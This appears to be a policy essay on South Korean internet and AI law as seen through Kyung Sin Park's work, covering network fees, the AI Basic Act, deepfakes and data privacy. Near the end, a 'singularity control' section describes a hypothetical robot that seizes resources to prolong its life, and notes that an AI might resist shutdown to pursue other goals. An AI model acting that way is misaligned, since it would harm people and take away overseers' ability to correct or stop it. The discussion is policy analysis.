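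The operator KT received Facebook's data and passed it on to customers of SK Broadband and LG U+. The new rule made KT pay for sending this data, so hosting popular content cost it money. Facebook rerouted its traffic to those customers through Hong Kong, which made access 4.5 times slower for SK Broadband's customers and 2.4 times slower for LG U+'s. The KCC fined Facebook 396 million won, but Facebook won in court at every level. It had meanwhile agreed to pay SK Broadband 20 billion won in network fees.

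Between December 2020 and September 2022, legislators proposed seven bills on the subject, most of which would have required large content companies to pay such fees. Open Net launched a petition against the bills, and Google promoted it in YouTube advertisements. The petition had about 260,000 signatures by late October 2022. Jeong and Ali see the campaign as part of Google's effort to make its commercial position look like a defence of the open internet.

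The operators argue that they serve two sets of customers, subscribers and content companies, and may charge both. Oh reports in *KTOA* the arguments their trade association made in October 2022. A Netflix witness had acknowledged in court that the company paid the US operators Comcast, AT&T and Verizon, and the association said US regulators had never treated such payments as a breach of net neutrality. The operators also said the fees they wanted from Google would be no more than 0.25% of its video advertising revenue. Fairness is also at issue, because Google accounted for about 27% of South Korea's daily traffic, while Korean companies such as Naver and Kakao, with less than 2% each in an earlier count, already paid.

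Open Net replied that the United States and many other countries forbid operators from charging senders for delivering traffic. It argued that the bills would turn a commercial negotiation into a legal duty that content providers would have to pay for.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things. In the United States, Netflix negotiated payments to operators for direct connections to their networks. Those deals show that an operator can sometimes obtain such a fee, but not that the law should guarantee one. Open Net therefore has a strong case against a legal duty to pay. It is less persuasive when it treats any payment as a threat to net neutrality, because somebody has to pay to build direct connections. However, subscribers already pay for access, and they request the videos.

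The bills had stalled by October 2022, but in October 2025 the legislator Choi Soo-jin argued that Google should pay at least 214.7 billion won. Park has since written a paper that, according to Open Net, proves that the sender-pays rule violates South Korea's free-trade agreement with the United States and the World Trade Organization's agreement on services. In a chapter for a Brazilian study, Open Net also argued that the rule reduces competition between operators.

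### International standards and networks

Outside South Korea, Park worked on rules for the same problems. In his CV, he describes himself as a "key drafting partner" in two sets of principles written by civil society groups. The Necessary and Proportionate Principles set human rights limits on communications surveillance and require an independent judicial authority to decide whether to allow it, a standard that South Korea's handover of user identities failed. Under the Manila Principles on Intermediary Liability, the law must not force a platform to restrict content without a judge's order, so KCSC takedowns did not comply.

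UC Irvine's page goes further and calls him a leading author of both documents. The Global Network Initiative repeats the phrase "key drafting partner", probably from Park's own biography. He also co-wrote a paper on good practice in intermediary liability, for a network of internet research centres.

He joined the Global Network Initiative, a group that includes technology and telecommunications companies, as an academic member in September 2015. By about 2022, UC Irvine listed him as a board member of the initiative and a member of the advisory network of the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments committed to internet freedom. Open Net's *open seminar* lists him on the programme of a coalition workshop in Seoul in March 2024, but that doesn't show whether he still holds either post.

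He is a former member of the High-Level Panel of Legal Experts on Media Freedom, which advised another group of governments. UC Irvine's page gives 2020 as the end date, although Open Net's board page still lists his membership.

Much of Open Net's recent work has been elsewhere in Asia. In 2025 it helped run a workshop in Kuala Lumpur on how age checks for internet users affect human rights. In June 2026 it spoke to Taiwan's communications regulator about state-sponsored content moderation, and in September it trained Malaysian lawyers to bring test cases on media freedom. Later that month it joined Indonesia's Tifa Foundation at a UN business and human rights forum to call for class actions and better remedies after data breaches. These accounts come from Open Net's own short notices, and it's too early to say whether the training has led to any lawsuits.

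## From internet law to AI policy

Park's work on AI goes back at least to 2021, when he and three researchers in Daejeon, South Korea, published a study of whether people want to punish machines. A 2017 report for the European Parliament had proposed a kind of legal personhood for robots so that they could pay for damage they caused. Scholars had argued over the idea, but nobody had studied what the public thought.

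For *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021) recruited 3,315 US residents through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They randomly assigned each participant to read about a harmful act in medicine or war. The agent was an AI program, a robot or a person, acting either alone or under human supervision. Participants rated the agent on four-point scales, apparently scored from 0 to 3.

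| Average rating | AI programs and robots | Humans |
|---|---:|---:|
| Responsibility | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| Punishment | 1.42 | 2.41 |
| Awareness of the act | 0.54 | 1.92 |

Participants who read about a machine also answered questions on a five-point scale centered on zero. They opposed letting it own assets (−0.96) or be physically independent (−0.55), which would leave a court with nothing to take away. They doubted that punishment would deter it (−0.75) or satisfy the wish for retribution (−0.89), though they thought it could learn from its mistakes (+0.55).

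Participants were more divided than these averages show, and many wanted no punishment for machines at all. The results held in a smaller, demographically representative sample of 244 people. But the study covered only two settings and didn't control for what participants already thought about AI. The researchers did not recommend punishing machines, but suggested that sharing liability among everyone involved in deploying a system would fit public opinion better.

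Park has sometimes overstated this result. In an October 2024 talk in Bangkok (Open Net, 2024), he said AI can't be punished because it has no separate existence, and added that "we proved that it is a wrong question to ask", though a survey can't prove that. He was more careful in a January 2026 lecture at UC Davis, published in Open Net's *AI regulation we need* (2026), where he said only that people were unwilling to give AI the freedom or assets that punishment requires.

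### Textbooks for machines

The Bangkok talk was mainly about universities. Park said the biggest problem with AI was that it would amplify the prejudice in its training data. He said developers could censor an AI's output, put humans back in charge or clean the data. He preferred cleaning the data, which he calls "sanitization". He thought universities were a good place to do it because someone has to judge which examples of human behaviour a machine should copy. In later talks he compared the data to a child's textbooks, which adults choose with care.

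He thought the EU's AI Act was wrong to require human control of "high-risk" uses. He argued that AI produces "information not actions" and that the same information can serve opposite ends. A system that distinguishes civilians from soldiers can help an army spare civilians or target them.

That distinction is hard to maintain now that AI agents carry out tasks themselves. Park came close to admitting this in New Delhi in February 2026. According to Open Net's *Privacy regulation applied to AI training, inference, and feedback loop* (2026), he discussed an agent that makes a $500 purchase its user would not have approved.

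At a meeting in Paris in February 2025, the day before he attended the AI Action Summit, Park discussed the state's role in governing AI. In *Why Ethical AI Governance must be Multi-stakeholder, not AI Safety Institutes*, Park (2025) accepts that government-backed safety institutes may do research on AI but objects to letting them regulate its ethics. Governments regulate food, drugs and aviation because each has its own dangers, and he asks what comparable "unique harm" AI presents.

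### Thinking as protected speech

Park gave his fullest answer that October, in his chapter on South Korea for Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues. The argument has five steps:

1. Societies regulate automation when it makes a risky activity riskier. Drivers need a licence and pedestrians don't, because a motor increases the harm a traveller can do.
2. AI automates thinking and decision-making.
3. Freedom of expression and opinion protects thinking because thinking alone harms nobody. Park relies here on John Stuart Mill's principle that society may restrict people only to prevent harm to others.
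4. Earlier software for writing and drawing also amplified harmful messages, yet governments did not regulate its use.
5. A rule that burdens AI must therefore address a specific harm and be proportionate to it. The harm usually comes from the activity in which people use AI, such as running a nuclear plant.

The third step is the weak one. Thoughts are harmless while they stay in someone's head, but a bank's system that refuses a loan affects the applicant, so Mill's principle would allow a rule about such refusals. Park's argument is much stronger for tools that help people write, because their product is speech.

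Park gives the example of a journalist at a commercial news outlet who uses ChatGPT to improve a story. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, covers businesses that develop AI or use it to provide "AI goods" or "AI services". Park reads those terms as including anything made with AI's help, so they would cover the story. Article 31 would then require the outlet to tell readers in advance that it uses generative AI and to label the story.

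Article 43 sets a fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000) for failing to give notice. Failing to label carries no fine, but the science ministry can investigate and order the outlet to correct the problem. Someone who posts AI videos on YouTube casually, not as a business, has neither duty.

Park calls these duties compelled speech. He questions why people who may speak anonymously or in code should have to reveal which software they used. He adds that Microsoft includes its AI assistant, Copilot, in its Office programs, so the duties could apply to many academics and novelists.

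For now the outlet has little reason to fear a fine, since the Act came with a one-year grace period, according to Chung (2026), in *Korea Introduces AI Basic Act to Promote Innovation and Trustworthy AI Governance*. The example also depends on Park's broad reading. Under a narrower reading, the outlet is just a customer of ChatGPT and the duties fall on OpenAI. Companies are also unsure about these rules. Of the 461 online queries the ministry's support desk had received by September 2026, 212 concerned transparency duties, according to 조 (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*.

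Park also objects to Article 33, which requires every AI business to assess whether its product is high-impact AI, the category for systems that may seriously affect life, safety or basic rights in listed fields. He thinks this pushes companies to show the government how they have automated their decisions. A former KCSC commissioner, he has long distrusted officials who can restrict speech without a judge, and he sees the same danger in the ministry's power to order corrections. But he concedes that labels don't block speech and that safety rules target real harms.

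### The deepfake laws

South Korea's Public Officials Election Act goes further with deepfakes. Article 82-8 bans making or sharing AI-generated images, sound or video for campaigning in the 90 days before an election if the material is "difficult to distinguish from the reality". Outside that period, campaigners must label such material.

The ban applies even if the material misleads nobody. In the chapter, Park gives the example of a candidate's photograph that AI has retouched to make the candidate look younger. At UC Davis he argued that a poor candidate who can't hire artists should be able to campaign with deepfakes. He also objects that the law has no exception for satire. An obvious caricature would fall outside the ban anyway, so the risk is to realistic parody.

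In October 2025, Park told a free speech conference in Nashville that Open Net had filed a constitutional challenge to the election ban. His speech, published by Open Net (2025), includes no filing date or case number. The 2026 headlines on Open Net's website, which run to September, include none about a ruling, so the case may well still be pending.

Park has mixed views on the law on sexual deepfakes. It allows up to seven years in prison for making or sharing one against the will of the person shown, and since October 2024 up to three years for possessing or viewing one. In Nashville he said the law "rightly" banned non-consensual deepfakes, but he objects that prosecutors don't have to show that the image is false or misleading. The law could therefore cover a nude caricature of a politician, or a genuine picture with only the colour of the sky changed. It may not even require nudity,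 since courts have applied a parallel offence to the filming of a woman in leggings.

In the chapter, Park treats the harm of a sexual deepfake as damage to reputation, which happens only when someone shares the deepfake. He therefore sees little justification for punishing private viewing. He argues that child abuse material is different because its viewers create demand for a crime.

But making a sexual deepfake against someone's will is also a crime in South Korea, so the argument about demand applies to these deepfakes too. A victim may also object to this use of her face even if everyone knows the picture is fake. Park's point about satire is much stronger than his point about falsity.

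### Access to data

In Nashville, Park said three aspects of AI need public intervention: access to training data, the privacy of people in the data, and the quality of the data.

Park worries that a few large platforms will control the data AI learns from. He wants people to have a stronger right to move their data from one service to another. In October 2025 Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, asked him whether a law requiring this would be good AI regulation. Park agreed and suggested going further by requiring platforms to work with one another, according to Open Net (2025). He also wants governments to pool their data for open-source AI.

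Copyright could block the use of much AI training data. Under guidelines that South Korea's culture ministry and copyright commission issued in January 2024, training on copyrighted works requires the owners' consent. Park replies that the country has had a US-style fair use rule since 2012 and that copyright protects expression, not ideas. He asks why a machine should need permission to read when a person doesn't.

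He gives the example of people who get their news from AI summaries and would know less if the *New York Times* kept its articles out of the training data. The newspaper might do so because those people no longer visit its website.

### Privacy and the ban on re-identification

His main privacy example is a South Korean rule meant to protect people. Researchers may use personal data without consent if they first pseudonymize it, and Article 28-5 of the data protection law forbids anyone to link the data back to a person.

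If a patient asks a hospital to stop using her records in a study, the hospital can answer that it is not allowed to find out which records are hers. The ban keeps her from exercising her rights to see her data and to halt its use. Under the GDPR, by contrast, pseudonymization is only one safeguard among several.

Open Net's *PIPA’s misguided derogation on pseudonymized data puts privacy at risk* (2020) criticized a neighbouring provision that removed people's rights over pseudonymized data. Park writes in the chapter that lawmakers later limited the provision to data used for research, archives and statistics, as Open Net had demanded.

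In July 2025, South Korea's Supreme Court ruled that pseudonymizing data doesn't count as processing it, so people can't stop it by using their right to halt processing. Park called the ruling "poorly thought-out" in a talk to Korean lawyers that September, which Open Net (2025) summarized. He fears that people will oppose all pseudonymization if they can't object to particular uses, which would leave less data for AI. He proposes treating pseudonymization as processing that needs no fresh consent but allows objections, and permitting re-identification when the person asks for it. Open Net had proposed a bill to relax the ban on re-identification about two years earlier, without success.

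This is more protective than the "data socialism" of his 2021 article might suggest, and more protective than the direction the legislature seemed to be taking in 2026. In May, a National Assembly committee approved a bill that would let companies use original, non-pseudonymized personal data to develop AI without consent, if the privacy regulator allowed it. Min described the bill in *Trusting the regulator, not the rules* as one plenary vote from passage.

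Park thinks developers can avoid many leaks by anonymizing training data. He cites the chatbot Lee Luda, which the South Korean company Scatter Lab trained on conversations that customers had submitted to its relationship-advice service. The chatbot gave out the real addresses of people in those conversations.

### Who chooses what AI learns

Park wants developers and civic groups to remove bias, hate and falsehood from training data. He has suggested that a law might force them to do this together, but that it should not specify what they remove and should forbid the government from moderating the data. He often cites Chinese AI that avoids questions about Tiananmen Square.

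Keeping the state out would prevent one kind of censorship, but someone would still decide which ideas to leave out of a model's training data. A regulator enforcing such a law would also have to judge whether developers had done enough, which is hard without looking at what they removed. Park doesn't explain who would choose the civic groups.

Independence from companies matters too. In Nashville he offered the Southeast Asian Collaborative Policy Network as an example of the cooperation he wants. In June 2026, that network and Google presented lessons from working together. Google, which builds AI, has also been a major donor to Open Net.

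The same distrust of the state explains his warning about "AI sovereignty", the push by governments to build national AI and control its data and output. He discussed it in a December 2025 talk at a National Endowment for Democracy event, published by Open Net (2025). The Endowment is a US foundation. One danger he sees is data localization, which forces companies to keep data inside the country, where the government can more easily censor and monitor it. Another is that officials will select the training data, so an authoritarian government could, for example, remove everything critical of a monarchy.

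Park accepts that a country may need to adjust a foreign model to local conditions. But he thinks keeping local data at home would backfire, because global models would have less information about the country. He said that without Korean material, the models would not produce answers favourable to South Korea's position on Dokdo, islets that Japan also claims. This argument is odd because he also wants training data to be less biased.

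### Singularity control

Park argues for limited regulation but makes one large exception, for the existential risks of AI. In his text for the Paris summit, published by Open Net (2025), he called these risks "real and a clear and present danger" and asked governments to act.

He argues that human thinking depends on human conditions, such as a separate body, scarce resources, a limited life and an instinct for survival. He thinks AI will become a conscious being, which he calls a "true singularity", only when someone gives it these conditions. Companies have avoided doing so because such a machine would escape their control and stop serving their shareholders.

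But a developer might try it if other approaches failed. Park imagines a robot released into human society with a limited battery, the ability to communicate and a command to prolong its life. It might take the power and chips it needed at people's expense.

He wants reviewers to check in advance that such experiments are sufficiently contained, much as institutional review boards approve research on human subjects. He calls this "singularity control". At UC Davis he also said that nobody should give AI an unlimited command such as "preserve your life at all cost". He mentioned Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which put human safety first, and discussions of a treaty similar to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

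Park takes the danger seriously, but his proposal covers a narrow set of cases. An AI can do damage through computers without having a body. In Park's own example at UC Davis, an AI launches nuclear missiles, which would require access to a launch system but not a robot's arms. An AI may also resist being switched off without being told to survive, because being switched off would prevent it from reaching some other goal.

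The AI Basic Act would cover some of these systems, since it imposes safety duties on developers that train AI with more than a set amount of computing power. Park criticised those duties in his October 2025 chapter, arguing that the government had given no reason to believe AI presents a clear danger. Eight months earlier, he had himself called the danger clear and present. He could answer that he meant AI with a body and a drive to survive, and that regulators can't identify such AI by the computing power used to train it. But that defence works only if his narrow account of the danger is right.

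### Extra rules, and a machine with "zero creativity"

His comments on high-impact AI are also hard to reconcile. In the chapter, he calls an extra layer of regulation "reasonable" in fields such as nuclear energy, because a machine rather than a person makes the decision. In Nashville the same month, he warned that such rules may make it harder to meet existing standards with AI, which could make these fields less safe and less fair.

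A rule might be justified in principle and still discourage a hospital from using a more accurate tool. But Park gave no example of that happening, and he doesn't weigh this drawback in the chapter.

At UC Davis, four days after the Act took effect, he was closer to the Nashville view. He argued against general rights to an explanation and to a human decision, although Article 34 of the Act requires providers of high-impact AI to plan for explanations and human management. He said the only explanation for an AI identifying a cat in a picture is that the picture looks like other pictures of cats, and that juries don't explain their verdicts either. He added that a private employer may lawfully reject an applicant for no reason.

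But an applicant may need an explanation to find out whether race was the reason. Article 34 also calls for a description of the training data, which Park himself considers far more revealing than the algorithm.

His arguments rest on his view of what AI is. In October 2025 he said that it isn't intelligent in any sense that an animal or a person is, and at UC Davis he described it as "Zero creativity! Just statistics." But AI systems had already found new results in mathematics. In December 2023 *Nature* published a paper on Google DeepMind's FunSearch, which uses a language model to write programs and an automatic check to keep the best ones. In an eight-dimensional grid, FunSearch found a larger set of points with no three in a line than any previously known.

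A system can't get such a result by averaging people's answers, because nobody had found it before. It may still work by statistics, but "zero creativity" is not a fair description. This matters for Park's policy because he relies on cleaning the data to control how AI behaves, and cleaning gives less control the further a model can go beyond its data.

### Critics who want a stronger Act

Many civil society groups have the opposite complaint about the Act. Park reports some of their objections in the chapter: the Act bans no AI practices, sets low fines and gives people harmed by AI no remedy. *AI Governance and Information Rights*, a Heinrich Böll Foundation interview about a coalition of such groups, adds the complaint that the science ministry shut civil society out of the drafting. *The government must accept the National Human Rights Commission of Korea’s recommendations*, by Korean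 civil society organizations, calls the Act biased towards industry and demands protection for people affected by AI.

Even the PSPD Law Center, which Park has directed, has taken part in this opposition. It was a contact for *국가AI행동계획안에 대한 시민사회 의견서 공개 및 민주적 통제 장치 마련 촉구 기자설명회* (2026), a press notice in which 13 groups, including PSPD, demanded democratic control of AI. They objected to a national plan that assumed the law would change to let AI companies use personal data in its original form.

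These critics think first about the people an AI system makes decisions about, while Park thinks first about those who use AI to think or speak. He responds that existing laws already cover dangerous fields. That is enough only if those laws let affected people find out what happened and complain.

Scholars and lawyers have criticized the Act as unclear. In *A Tough Balancing Act*, Do Hyun Park (a different scholar from Kyung Sin Park), Cho and Lim argue that pursuing innovation and safety together has made South Korea's AI rules confusing and sometimes inconsistent. In November 2026 Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, said it was uncertain who owed which duties under the Act. She also saw gaps in the procedures for assigning liability and compensating victims when an AI acts on its own and causes an accident (김 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*).

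Unclear duties could discourage people from using AI, which is the effect Park fears. But the government could reduce that risk with clearer definitions, without accepting his view that using AI is a form of protected thought.
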